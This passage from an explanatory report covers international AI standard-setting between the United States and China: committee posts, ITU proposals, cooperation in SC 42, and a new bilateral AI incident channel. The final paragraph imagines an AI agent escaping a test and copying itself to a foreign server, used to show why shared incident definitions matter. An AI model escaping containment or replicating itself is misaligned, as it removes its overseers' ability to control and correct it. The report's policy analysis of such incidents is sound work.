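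A government that doesn't get the standard it wants in one forum can try another. Several standards are then more likely to cover the same subject, unless one body adopts another's text. Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, warns that ISO and IEC may lose influence as nationalism displaces professional judgement. If standards overlapped, a developer that wants to sell everywhere would have to meet several of them, while one that prefers weak rules could choose the forum that suits it.

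### Does Chinese participation change the standards?

China's participation in international standards bodies is easier to measure than its influence. Barrett compiled more than two decades of ISO and IEC records and found that China's leadership posts at ISO grew from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023. By 2024, China took part in 763 ISO committees and subcommittees, more than any large Western country. At IEC, it held 15 secretariats, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States.

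Barrett compared these posts with patents in force and scientific articles, two rough measures of innovation. On these measures, China's rise mostly reflects its growing economy and technical output, while European countries hold more posts than expected from their output. Barrett concludes that any capture or distortion of ISO and IEC is "yet to become apparent", though it could emerge later.

This is evidence against the claim that China has taken over the standards bodies, but it does not show who shaped the texts, and neither does the headcount of JTC 21's experts. Nationality can also be misleading because, as Barrett points out, an American company with offices in several countries could pay for experts on several national delegations.

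Most of the evidence that Chinese experts affect the content of standards comes from individual cases. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare proposals, drafts and published standards, then estimate what the committee would have written without those experts. Barrett urges standards bodies to publish more about votes and proposals, which would make such a study easier.

In 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Critics feared that developing countries would adopt the resulting standards as policy. The same year, Huawei and Chinese state organisations proposed that the ITU redesign the internet's basic protocols, a plan known as "New IP". Western governments and internet engineers objected that it would duplicate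 existing work and could give states more control over users, and the ITU did not adopt it.

International standards also influence Chinese ones. In October 2025 China published a national standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risks. It draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance that European bodies adopted in 2024, and on a Chinese translation of ISO's general risk standard. SESEC expects European companies to find considerable overlap with their preparations for the AI Act. But the Chinese standard also counts "information cocoons", where people see only content that matches their existing views, as a core safety risk.

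### Cooperation despite the rivalry

The most consistent evidence of cooperation comes from technical committees. American and Chinese experts have worked together in SC 42 since its first meeting, through export controls and several changes in relations between their governments. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023) found that experts from rival countries readily collaborate on technical AI standards, but that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The study attributes the difference to each organisation's membership, the issues it discusses and the kind of strategic game its members are playing. It describes its evidence as preliminary.

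ISO, IEC and ITU brought governments, companies and researchers together for an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. The three organisations used it to coordinate their work and encourage wider participation. Such a summit can reduce duplication, but the organisers cannot make the United States or China adopt a standard.

Some researchers from rival countries are working together outside the formal bodies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, lists contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and the University of Cambridge. It calls for safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and for ways to check whether developers keep their commitments. These goals closely resemble those of NAAIMES, to which China doesn't belong. However, the report lists no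 contributors from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, and it leaves out military uses, where agreement would probably be hardest.

The two governments have also begun to talk directly. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November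 that no written statement from the talks included this.

Neither phrase is specific enough for a laboratory to follow or an inspector to check. The incident channel is more promising because it needs common definitions to work well. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and copied itself to a server in Shanghai, officials would need to know whether this counts as an incident, how soon to report it, and which technical details to send. American and Chinese specialists could write those rules without deciding whose safety tests are better. Both governments would have a reason to use them, since each would want a prompt warning from the other.
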